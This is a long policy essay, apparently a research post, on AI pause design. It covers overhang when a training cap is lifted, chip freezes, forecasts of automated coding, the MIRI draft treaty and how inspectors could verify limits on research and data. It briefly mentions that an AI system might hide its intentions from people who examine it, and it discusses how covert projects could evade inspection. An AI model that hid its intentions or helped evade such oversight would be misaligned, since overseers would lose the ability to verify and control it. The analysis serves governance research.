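Belrose is right about a fairly quick exit, but the effect is modest. Spreading the extra computing over 16 months makes progress about a quarter faster than normal, which is much less alarming than a sudden sixfold jump. If computing rises fivefold each year, progress is no faster than normal.

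The size of each step matters as well. If governments raised the cap fivefold once a year, each increase would be almost as large as the jump they were trying to avoid. Raising it by half every three months gives about the same yearly growth in much smaller steps. Finke's conditions would make small, regular steps difficult, because waiting for a council that meets once a year, or for a research result that takes three years, would produce a few large increases at irregular times. Governments could solve this by treating a met condition as permission to begin a fixed schedule of small increases, which they could halt if something went wrong.

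If the cap rises fivefold each year, the two-year pause needs another two years and eight months of enforcement, making the whole period longer than a US presidential term. Throughout it, companies would own chips that they were not allowed to use together for the largest runs, and the temptation to break the cap would be greatest at the start of the exit. A coalition with barely enough support to pass a two-year cap may not be able to keep one in place for almost five years. The reply to Belrose therefore holds only if the authority behind the pause lasts until the exit is complete.

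### Would governments lift it at all?

Barnett has the opposite worry, that a pause may go on too long. The longer it lasts, the bigger the jump people expect when it ends. Because governments can foresee this, they may keep extending the pause, or lift it so slowly that it works much like a permanent ban. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of long legal restrictions on AI with no predictable end. A requirement to prove safety before lifting the pause would be especially hard to meet, because an AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely.

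Barnett's main example is Germany, which ordered a three-month halt at some of its nuclear power stations in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The halt became part of a permanent phase-out. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, gives general reasons to expect other temporary bans to become permanent too. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and it is now defending the status quo. The industry that opposes the ban has probably lost money and influence by then.

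Even when governments lift a ban, they seldom lift all of it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary stop to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The following year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the stop with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

Heninger and Barnett draw opposite conclusions from much the same pattern. Heninger sees it as a reason not to expect a jump, since a jump requires a restriction to end quickly and completely. Barnett sees a risk that a temporary pause may become permanent and require extensive policing. The two criticisms of a pause, that it creates an overhang and that it may never end, therefore weaken each other. If governments are too afraid of overhang to lift the cap, companies can't use the overhang unless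 the agreement collapses. There is less reason to fear a permanent ban if governments lift the cap readily.

A published schedule of small increases would address part of Barnett's worry, because the exit would go ahead unless governments acted to stop it. It would also give developers a date to prepare for, as Finke warns, but a small first increase would give them little to prepare for. A later government could still suspend the schedule, and Germany's example suggests that a single frightening accident might be enough to make it do so.

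### What happened after other restrictions

If stored-up progress usually bursts out when a restriction ends, the history of other technologies should contain examples. Heninger searched for them in two datasets, one with 135 records, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and one with 21 case studies of possible sudden leaps in progress. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Where this pattern appeared, Heninger checked whether something external had caused the pause and whether better inputs explained the recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

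The closest match was the land speed record, which jumped in 1963 after a long standstill that began in 1939. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed jets for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and another pause soon followed.

Other cases looked similar at first but had different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled because the next design needed three advances at once, and then it caught up. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as one design replaced another. No law or war had held back progress in either case. When the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. However, Heninger found no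 usable data on production costs.

After publication, a reader suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as a comparison. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships and the size of their guns, and it ended in 1936 after Japan withdrew. It resembles an AI training cap more than most treaties do because it set numerical limits on weapons that nobody had built yet. Aircraft kept improving while the treaty was in force.

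Heninger examined the total tonnage of the great powers' navies and found possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the others. American tonnage rose almost sixfold from 1940 to 1945. This is poor evidence, though, because the data mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserve ships, and some figures appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. Countries also build ships mainly according to how threatened they feel. The United States was fighting a world war in those years and would have built a huge fleet with or without a treaty.

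Heninger concludes that overhang is uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or slower. Heninger's search supports the first claim better than the second, because it found hardly any restrictions that ended completely while the inputs kept improving. This suggests that such endings are rare, but it leaves few cases from which to judge what would happen to AI after one.

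A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a more specific objection. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so pausing that research leaves little to catch up on. AI may be different because its bottleneck may be computing, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. Heninger's study partly answers this objection. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so pausing record attempts could not slow the engines' development. AI, however, is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so banning it would reduce the money spent on improving them.

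That answer works for a ban on all AI, but a cap on the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place, just as airlines kept buying jet engines. So the only partial example of overhang the search found is also the one most like a capped AI industry. Once private buyers could get jet engines, a jet-powered car broke the record within about five years. A cap that rises in small steps would prevent a similar leap in AI, but only while governments can still enforce it.

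## What does freezing the growth of AI computing achieve by itself?

A training cap lets companies buy chips that they are not yet allowed to use together, which is how hardware overhang builds up. Governments could instead stop the world's AI computing from growing and let companies train whatever they like on the chips they already own. New methods would then go straight into new models, so little algorithmic progress would pile up unused. AI would still improve, at a speed that depends on how well researchers can find better methods without more chips.

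### Data centres, factories and designs

A halt to new data centres would not stop companies from designing and making chips. Operators could replace the chips in existing buildings with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity, and buyers could store the rest until the halt ended. The stored chips would be hardware overhang, but they would need data centres to run in. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time for a large data centre at one to two years, so the extra computing would arrive over that period. The fastest builder so far needed only about four months.

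A cap on chip production acts earlier in the supply chain, and its effect depends on its level. A year's output at the current pace adds about 90 percent to the existing stock of computing power, so holding production at that pace for two years leaves 2.8 times as much as at the start. The stock grows to 3.8 times its starting size if the cap limits the number of chips instead of their computing power, and if computing power per chip rises by 49 percent a year, as computing power per dollar has recently. The stock stays at its present size only if production stops completely.

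Such a halt would not have to close the factories. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI chips and phone chips share some infrastructure but differ enough for inspectors to tell them apart. Who could enforce the halt depends on the supply chain.

A freeze on chip design would still let factories make today's chips in growing numbers. Spending on chips has been rising by about 68 percent a year. If that continued and prices stayed the same, the stock of chips would grow 4.2-fold in two years.

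| Measure | What still grows | AI computing after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 6.25× |
| No new data centres | Chip production, chip designs | Up to 6.25×, but much of it in storage |
| No new chip designs | The number of chips | 4.2× |
| Production held at today's pace | The number of chips, more slowly | 2.8× |
| No new AI chips | Designs on paper | 1× |

A complete halt to chip production leaves the smallest overhang, because no new chips are waiting to be switched on when it ends. Engineers might have better designs ready, but factories would still have to produce them. Even in normal times, buying tens of thousands of AI chips takes very roughly half a year, according to Epoch AI. The forecasts below all concern computing that stops growing or grows more slowly. Only banning new data centres, or holding production at today's pace, would probably have a smaller effect.

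### Why research slows down too

Researchers find better training methods largely by trying them out, and the trials need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computing spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while the equation settles into a simple rule:

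growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing used for experiments keeps growing. If that computing stays constant, each year's experiments yield a smaller percentage gain than the previous year's.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing for research also grew at a steady rate. In their model, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon. If human researchers also count as an input, the reduction is about 45 percent. The relation is linear, so in that case stopping the growth of computing would eventually remove about nine tenths of the progress.

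They also estimated the effect of a slowdown in OpenAI's own forecast, in which its spending on computing grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the time leading up to them falls in the period of slow growth.

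A test of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in training computation. A single slope relating computation to time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its computation. This supports the half of the argument that says more training computation lengthens time horizons at a steady rate. The other half, where the freeze matters most, is an assumption that algorithmic progress needs ever more experiments.

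### A freeze in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Lifland used to estimate the effect of Amodei's waiting period. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. In 2026 a member of the project used it to work out what would happen if computing for both experiments and training stopped growing, under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

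| Computing stops growing | Automated coding | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A freeze in 2027 delays automated coding by nine years, while a freeze in 2029 delays it by only one. But even the later freeze triples the time between automated coding and superintelligence, which arrives around 2035 instead of 2031. A government that wants time between AI that can do research and AI that outclasses everyone may value those three extra years more than the one-year delay before them.

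The project member also rebuilt the result by hand. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much computing for experiments gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. This computing now grows about threefold a year, and the model has it slowing to twofold by 2030. Extra computing therefore raises research effort by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.55 each year, say 1.4. A hundredfold increase in human labour gives perhaps three times the effort. As the workforce grows only 1.5- to 2-fold a year, labour adds a factor of about 1.15. The share of growth in effort that comes from computing is then

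ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7

A freeze removes that 70 percent, so software progress falls toward 30 percent of its usual speed. The decline is gradual because a laboratory can still run as many experiments on the first day of a freeze as it did the day before, and loses only the additional experiments it would have run in later years. The project member estimated by eye, from a graph of the decline, that software progress would average about half its usual speed over the first twelve years.

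The equation for ideas gives nearly the same answer. With research effort in place of E, and effort growing at 30 percent of its former rate, software progress runs at the following share of normal speed:

| Length of the freeze | Average speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% |
| 2 years | 78% |
| 5 years | 63% |
| 12 years | 49% |

The last step is to include the computing used for training. Growth in that computing supplies roughly half of all progress at the frontier, and a freeze removes it at once. The other half of progress continues at half its usual rate, so overall progress falls to a quarter of normal, and twelve years under a freeze produce as much progress as three ordinary years. In the model, automated coding was about three years away at the start of 2027.

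### How much overhang is left

Under a freeze, algorithms would improve about 5.5-fold over two years, compared with ninefold at their normal rate of threefold a year. If companies can still train on the chips they have, they would use these improvements as they arrive, so almost no overhang would remain at the end of the two years. Effective compute at the frontier would grow 5.5-fold instead of the usual 225-fold, a severe slowdown equivalent to about eight months of ordinary progress in 24.

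If governments froze the growth of AI computing and also banned the largest training runs, companies could make a 5.5-fold jump on the day the ban ended. Without the freeze, the jump would be 56-fold. The freeze removes all of the chips' contribution to the jump and some of the contribution from research. Holding back one input therefore reduces the overhang here, whereas *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* predicts that doing so would backfire.

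Two years is too short for most of the effect on research, however, since research falls to half speed only after about four years of frozen computing. Slowing it that much sooner would require limits on the research itself. The freeze does more in a long pause. After five years without large runs, the jump would be about 32-fold, equal to some 15 months of ordinary progress. If chips were frozen but research were unaffected, it would be 243-fold, equal to two years of progress.

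### Why an early freeze does so much more

A freeze stops new chips from being added but leaves existing ones in use. If the stock grows two- to threefold a year, freezing it in 2029 instead of 2027 leaves it four to nine times as large. By 2029 the laboratories are also much closer to automated coding, with a little over a year to go, so they reach it when the freeze has barely begun to slow research.

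The nine-year delay is a poor guide today because the delay depends more on how many years remain before automated coding than on the calendar date. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the new date is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come about a year and a half before the milestone. The 2029 freeze in the original calculation had a similar lead time, so one or two years is a better guess at the delay than nine. And no government could negotiate and enforce a worldwide freeze by January 2027.

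The project's figures therefore give advocates of a freeze a reason to hurry, but they also suggest that much of the opportunity to delay automated coding has gone. The longer period between automated coding and superintelligence depends less on when the freeze begins. It lasted four years after the late freeze and more than five after the early one.

### Do better methods need bigger computers?

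Chips may matter to algorithms in a second way. Some methods, including the transformer, save more computing in larger training runs, so part of what looks like progress in methods may come from using more chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers the most detailed evidence. It starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computation each model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

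The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see which gains grew with scale. Two changes stood out: the move to the transformer and a later correction to how developers divide computation between model size and data. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the results account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the better division a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 1,300. Everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88 percent of the gain.

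If that is typical, a freeze slows algorithmic progress immediately, before the missing experiments have any effect. Over this period, developers' computing budgets grew about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with them. But the largest transformer in these experiments had only about 29 million adjustable values, and the 88 percent figure is extrapolated far beyond that size. The figure also reflects a single exceptional invention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats efficiency gains as equal at every scale because the data were too sparse to test alternatives.

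*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted known improvements into those that depend on scale and those that don't. The most important ones tended to depend on scale. In tests on a small model, the scale-dependent improvements did nothing or slightly harmed performance, while the others helped at every size tested. These results point in the same direction as the larger study's, but small-model tests are weak evidence of how big the effect would be at the frontier.

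A freeze also lets laboratories keep training at today's scale. A laboratory that discovers a new scale-dependent method during the freeze can still try it in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and gain whatever advantage the method gives at that size. But the laboratory can't increase that advantage by building a larger cluster.

Researchers might respond to a freeze by looking harder for algorithmic improvements that work with any amount of computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* expects such a shift if the supply of hardware stops growing. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* sees no particular reason for algorithmic progress to speed up, since developers have been improving efficiency all along. The scarcity of chips in 2026 supports Epoch AI's view, because companies already pay heavily for computing and a freeze would only strengthen an incentive they have had for years. Some shift still seems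 likely, and it would make the slowdown somewhat milder than the models suggest.

### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with people still involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. Gemini 4 Argon still scored above the laboratory's long-run trend, which Google credited to more computing and more organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

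That fits the view that chips drive progress, and a freeze would have withheld at least one of the two ingredients. But Google didn't say how much each contributed, and a company's explanation of one model is modest evidence. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

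METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic and found that AI's own work played a much larger role there. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speedup, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

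Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that computing limits research and labour does not. This assumption is a serious problem because progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips if AI systems can supply much better research labour. AI systems doing research also need chips, so a freeze limits how many can work at once, but a more capable or more efficient model gets more research out of the same hardware. In the AI Futures Model, more coding labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 15 before the shortage of experiments stops any further gain. A 15-fold increase equals nearly six years of ordinary growth in effort.

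The most useful thing to learn from Anthropic's data would be whether such a ceiling exists and how near it is, but outsiders can't learn this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

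### The chips that already exist

The forecasts also assume that the computing used for training stops growing on the day of the freeze. Companies could keep it growing for a while by dividing their chips differently. OpenAI's final training runs took roughly 5 percent of its computing in 2025. Raising that share to 20 percent would allow a run four times as large, which normally takes ten months of growth. Putting all its computing into one run would allow a run 20 times as large, or nearly two years' growth, but the company would have to stop serving customers and running experiments. Moving chips from customers to experiments would help less. If OpenAI doubled its research computing this way, research effort would rise by about a third, equal to seven months' growth.

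Some people think the existing stock is enough for superhuman AI, however companies use it. In the discussion where the AI Futures calculation appeared, one participant guessed that ending all processor production worldwide would make reaching such AI take only 1.3 to 3 times as long. Another replied that running a known recipe in a single data centre is much easier than discovering it there, and that discovery may depend on building ever larger models and studying how they train. The two disagree about what current AI lacks. Today's chips will probably be enough if the missing piece is a matter of engineering and many small experiments, but a freeze could prevent superhuman AI for a long time if that piece appears only in models larger than anyone can now train.

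The calculation is most sensitive to the estimate that ten times the computing gives 2.5 times the research effort, and that estimate is a judgement. If the true figure were 1.5, computing would supply a little over half of the growth in effort, and software progress would average about 65 percent of normal speed over twelve years. If it were 5, the average would be about 35 percent. Software progress slows considerably across this whole range, but the inputs are much too uncertain to support a forecast as precise as "2039".

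Even on the middle estimate, five years of research during a freeze would make the same chips about 32 times as effective, so a model that once required 100,000 chips would require about 3,000. The frozen stock of chips grows more dangerous each year unless governments also restrict research.

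## Does a lasting pause have to restrict research and data as well?

MIRI thinks a lasting pause has to restrict research and data as well as computing, and it has drafted the most complete agreement based on that view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The agreement would limit training, control chips and ban some kinds of research.

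### What the MIRI draft would ban

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have banned it, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low partly because better methods make small runs more capable every year.

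Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have 120 days to move it to a site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen of these chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster just under the limit could do a banned run only very slowly.

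People could keep using existing AI models. An international technical body could also exempt specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and medical tools, even when training them takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The research rules cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and advances in AI chip design and manufacturing. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. An earlier draft, *Article VIII*, covered any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all AI research outside machine learning. The November 2025 version restricts only work that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This spares more harmless research, but officials would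 have to judge in advance what a line of work is likely to lead to.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would offer whistleblowers asylum. Inspectors at medium-sized training runs would look for methods that aren't on the approved list, since these would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

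### Why restrict research at all?

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. One is that as research steadily progresses, inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary consumer computers become dangerous.

Progress also comes in leaps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The 352-fold estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* would equal more than five years. Governments would at least be able to see steady progress weakening the agreement, but they might get no warning of a leap.

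The remaining reason is that a different approach to AI might succeed with far less computing than today's models need. Inspectors would then learn little from counting chips. Nobody knows how likely this is, and research into such an approach would also be the hardest kind for inspectors to detect.

These reasons are mainly about whether a pause can keep working, not about overhang. But the research ban also affects overhang, because the draft sets its training cap so low. With methods improving threefold a year, developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need about four years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Until then, better methods would accumulate without producing anything more capable than existing AI. After that, the cap would no longer stop developers from surpassing today's best models. A research ban would prevent both outcomes, if it worked.

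### How quickly the necessary cluster shrinks

Suppose that a dangerous model, which nobody has built yet, would need 100,000 chips today. If methods improve r-fold a year, the same model will need only N chips, for the same training time, after t years, where

t = ln(100,000 / N) / ln r

| Chips needed | 3× a year, research at half speed | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
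| 10,000 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 100 | 13 years | 6 years | 3 years | 20 months |
| 16 | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty with clusters of fewer than 100. The rows therefore show roughly how long a pause could last at different levels of inspection.

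The 60-fold column is probably too pessimistic here, because it measures catching up to existing models, and developers can't copy the dangerous model before someone builds it. Until then, threefold to tenfold is a better guide.

Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) takes a stricter view in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett thinks governments would probably need to limit some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The table supports this only if progress is very fast and inspectors can't find clusters smaller than 10,000 chips. If they can find clusters of 1,000, a covert project of this kind could be hard to hide during a pause of two to four years, even with research unrestricted. But legal models would keep improving under the cap, and that may concern Barnett more.

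In a ten-year pause, however, the model would fit on 16 chips after eight years if progress were threefold a year. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal 48 to 160 such machines. A single PC would have enough computing power, though perhaps not enough memory, after about 12 years, or about six if progress were tenfold a year. Chips would also get cheaper. If the performance a dollar buys keeps rising 49 percent a year, computing power equal to 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $20,000 eight years later. The draft restricts research on chips partly for reasons like these.

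So a lasting pause has to slow research, but it doesn't have to stop it. Halving the speed of progress would double every duration in the table, and cutting it to a quarter would stretch the eight years to 32. The critics' second premise, that governments must freeze each input, is therefore too strong.

Freezing the stock of AI chips might do this without any ban on research. In the AI Futures Project's model, a freeze would extend the eight years to about 18. That estimate depends on a judgement about how much researchers need additional chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives less reason for hope about caps on computing.

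Sudden leaps make all these figures less reliable. A single improvement the size of the transformer's 7.2-fold gain would take nearly two years off the times in the 3× column. If research ran at half speed, it would take off three and a half years, because slower research would need that long to produce the same gain. Leaps would presumably be rarer if fewer people were looking for them.

A covert project could also train for two years instead of three months, which would cut the number of chips it needs to an eighth. If methods improve threefold a year, this gains almost nothing, since waiting two years for better methods cuts the number to a ninth. But if research runs at half that speed, the two-year run would finish about two years sooner than a project that waited until it could train on the same number of chips in three months. The more a ban slows research, the more inspectors have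 to worry about small clusters that run for a long time.

### The chips would still be there

The MIRI draft leaves hardware overhang in place. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips, and companies could use them to run existing models. The coalition's governing council could cap yearly production but wouldn't have to.

Suppose the agreement collapsed after two years. If it had stopped improvements in chip design while spending on chips kept rising at its recent rate, there would be 4.2 times as much AI computing as at the start. If the research ban had also held perfectly, the first new model could use 4.2 times the effective compute of the last one before the agreement. That is about six months of ordinary progress, compared with 18 months after a cap alone. The real increase would probably be smaller, because such a strict limit on training would reduce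 demand for chips.

Scher and colleagues discuss this mainly as a problem of breakout time, the time a state would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement. They acknowledge that existing chips shorten breakout time. If the coalition scrapped the chips and their supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips, because running today's AI is useful and they think inspectors can verify how owners use them. They are optimistic that good verification, with the political will to enforce the rules, would stop a rogue state.

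Some details of the draft support that answer. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and the coalition could use the year to make sure the state didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one with 2025's methods. A state that wanted to break out would then have to rewire its data centres.

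But all of this depends on enforcement, which would be weakest if the United States or China left the agreement, because no coalition could easily take chips away from either. The draft therefore protects better against a small state that cheats than against the agreement's collapse, when the overhang would matter most.

### Can anyone limit data?

Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover computing, algorithms and data, so that advances in one don't make up for limits on another. Data may be the most important of the three to restrict effectively, if it accounts for most algorithmic progress. In support of that premise, Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't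 look different enough to explain such a gap.

A research ban that left out data would therefore delay progress much less than one that included it. If progress is tenfold a year and better data accounts for half of it on a logarithmic scale, a perfect ban on algorithm research would still leave progress of about 3.2-fold a year. The 100,000-chip model would then fit on 16 chips after seven and a half years instead of four. If data accounted for three quarters, the ban would add only about one year.

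Limiting data directly looks very difficult. Much new training data is synthetic, meaning text or code that one model generates and developers use to train another. Generating it is ordinary inference, which the MIRI draft allows. A million worked solutions to mathematics problems could be for a school publisher or for a training run. Developers also build training environments, which are collections of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises. An environment for programming can consist of ordinary software and its existing tests. Data production has no equivalent of chip factories, where inspectors could see nearly all the output by watching a few sites.

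Governments could instead control data at the point where developers train on it. The MIRI draft partly does this. It counts data curation and generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and it requires developers to show inspectors all of their training data and code before any run above 10²² FLOP. The draft doesn't limit how much data anyone may collect, buy or generate, and neither do the other pause designs discussed so far.

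Inspecting the data would be unpopular and only partly effective. American and Chinese companies would have to show their most valuable trade secrets to inspectors from the other country. The data might also include medical or bank records. Scher and colleagues would allow only supervised access, with a log of who saw what and protections against copying. Inspectors could recognise a new kind of data, or a collection that was clearly the output of a stronger model. They would find it much harder to tell whether familiar-looking data had improved, since the usual way to find out is to train a model on it.

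Small training runs leave a larger gap. Post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large amount of text, can add a lot of capability with little computation. Epoch AI lists one estimate that a single post-training innovation usually improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training computation would, and another that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase on some science and mathematics tests. Under the draft, a developer could refine an existing model with up to 10²² FLOP without showing anybody the data. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in a week, and inspectors could not easily tell how many such runs had gone into one model.

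The best hope for limiting data may therefore be indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data because they can sell the models they train with it. If they could no longer release more capable models, they would have little reason for most of that spending. A state with a covert project would still want good data, but would have to produce it without a large commercial industry to buy from.

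### How many people would have to stop?

A ban on research is easier to enforce if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues count 2,708 contributors named in the publications for six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

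Governments could keep in touch with several thousand people, and they have done similar things before. In 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. *Restricting Dangerous Research* reviews earlier limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research. US law still treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996.

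The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard, while a better training method requires only computers. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100s without inspection.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much extra labour and computing add to research. Applying those estimates in reverse gives a rough idea of how much a ban would slow it. If a ban removed 99 percent of researchers and the rest kept all the chips, about a third of the research effort would remain. If it instead removed 99 percent of the computing for experiments, about 16 percent would remain. Removing 99 percent of both would leave about 5 percent.

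These estimates come from growing laboratories and may not apply to a field that has lost almost all its researchers. But they suggest that a ban aimed only at researchers would achieve less than hoped, and would work much better alongside control of the chips used for experiments. The MIRI draft includes both measures. A ban on publishing should also help, because anyone who continued in secret would have few new ideas from others to build on.

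Secret state programmes are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware. Peter Barnett points out that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, just as they may refuse access to military data centres. Such refusals are a problem even if no secret programme exists, because each side has to convince the other that it isn't running one. A secret programme that recruited well-known researchers might at least attract attention.

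The draft allows surprise inspections of suspicious sites, but the governing council must approve each one by consensus. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers.

A ban that one side evades may also be worse in one respect than no ban. When researchers publish openly, most developers learn of improvements at about the same time. Under a ban, only the cheating state would have the new methods, and its rivals might not know how small a cluster it needed. Whether this outweighs the benefit of slower progress depends on how much a small, isolated group can achieve. Such a group of human researchers probably couldn't achieve much, at least within a few years.

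### When AI does the research

Interviews and employment records won't reveal research done by AI systems. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research substantially by themselves, so the draft could let people keep using them. They added that a model able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference too, which would be more invasive. Peter Barnett warns that such systems would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

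Some models can now do part of this work better than experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and learn from the results, on eight tasks that resemble work at a frontier laboratory, such as choosing training data or refining a language model. The models only proposed experiments. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code in every trial, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use a single H100 for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

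Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took them 23. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a human attempt cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

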